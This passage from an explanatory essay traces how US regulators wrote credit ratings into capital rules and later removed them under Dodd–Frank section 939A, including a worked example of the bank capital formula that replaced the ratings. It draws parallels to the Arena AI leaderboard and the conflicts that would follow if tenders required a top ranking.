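Regulators then began using the ratings in their rules. In 1936 a US bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to let brokers hold less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised. Under rules that bank regulators adopted in 2001, banks had to hold $1.6 million of capital against $100 million of mortgage securities with the top rating, but $8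 million against the same amount with the lowest investment-grade rating.

In the 1970s the agencies also started charging the borrowers they rated instead of the investors who used the ratings. A borrower could then take its business to whichever agency rated it more generously. The capital rules made this worse, because a high rating saved investors money even if they did not believe it.

Arena likewise earns money from companies whose models it ranks, but no law gives its rankings this kind of value. If tenders required a top-ten ranking, developers would need Arena even if they didn't trust its measurements, and Arena would have less to lose from measuring badly.

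Credit rating agencies gave many securities backed by risky mortgages their highest ratings. The Reason Foundation argues that this leniency drew too much money into mortgages and inflated house prices. When homeowners defaulted, the agencies cut the ratings, and many institutions faced higher capital requirements at the same time. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that federal regulations had sometimes required ratings that proved "highly misleading".

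The defaults proved the credit ratings wrong, but no later event would show that an Arena score is a bad guide to safety, because the score predicts only how people will vote.

### Taking the ratings out again

Congress responded with the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. The Federal Reserve found most of its references in the capital rules for banks, according to the law firm Orrick.

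Removing the ratings took more than a decade. The SEC (2014) removed them from its rules on brokers' finances almost four years after the Act. It removed them from Regulation M, which guards against manipulation when companies sell new securities, only in June 2023. Regulation M's new test uses statistical models of credit risk. De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, notes that the agencies struggled to agree on a valid substitute.

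Bank regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities and similar products with a formula, for which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation released a calculation tool (Financial Services Perspectives' *Simplified Supervisory Formula Approach (SSFA) tool*). The formula starts from the capital that a bank would need if it held the underlying loans itself, often 8%, and raises that figure as loans fall into serious arrears. If 20% of the loans are in arrears, the adjusted figure is:

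(1 − 0.20) × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 16.4%

The formula then compares this with the losses that other investors must absorb first. If they absorb the first 20% of losses, the bank needs about $6.6 million of capital for each $100 million it holds. With only 5% of loans in arrears, the bank needs the minimum of $1.6 million.

A bank can check every number in this calculation, and nobody has to pay for an opinion. But the formula does not distinguish between careful and reckless lending until borrowers stop paying. In the years before 2008, it would have missed some of the danger that the agencies missed.

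The evidence that the reform improved ratings is poor. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, found no sign that corporate bond ratings became more accurate or informative after the Act. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The researchers think the agencies were protecting their reputations, because after a scandal over generous ratings, an agency risks less blame for being too harsh than for being too generous.

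Their study cannot show whether section 939A itself worked, because the Act also made the agencies easier to sue and strengthened their supervision. Section 939A was meant to make banks and investors depend less on ratings, and it could have succeeded at that even if the ratings got worse.
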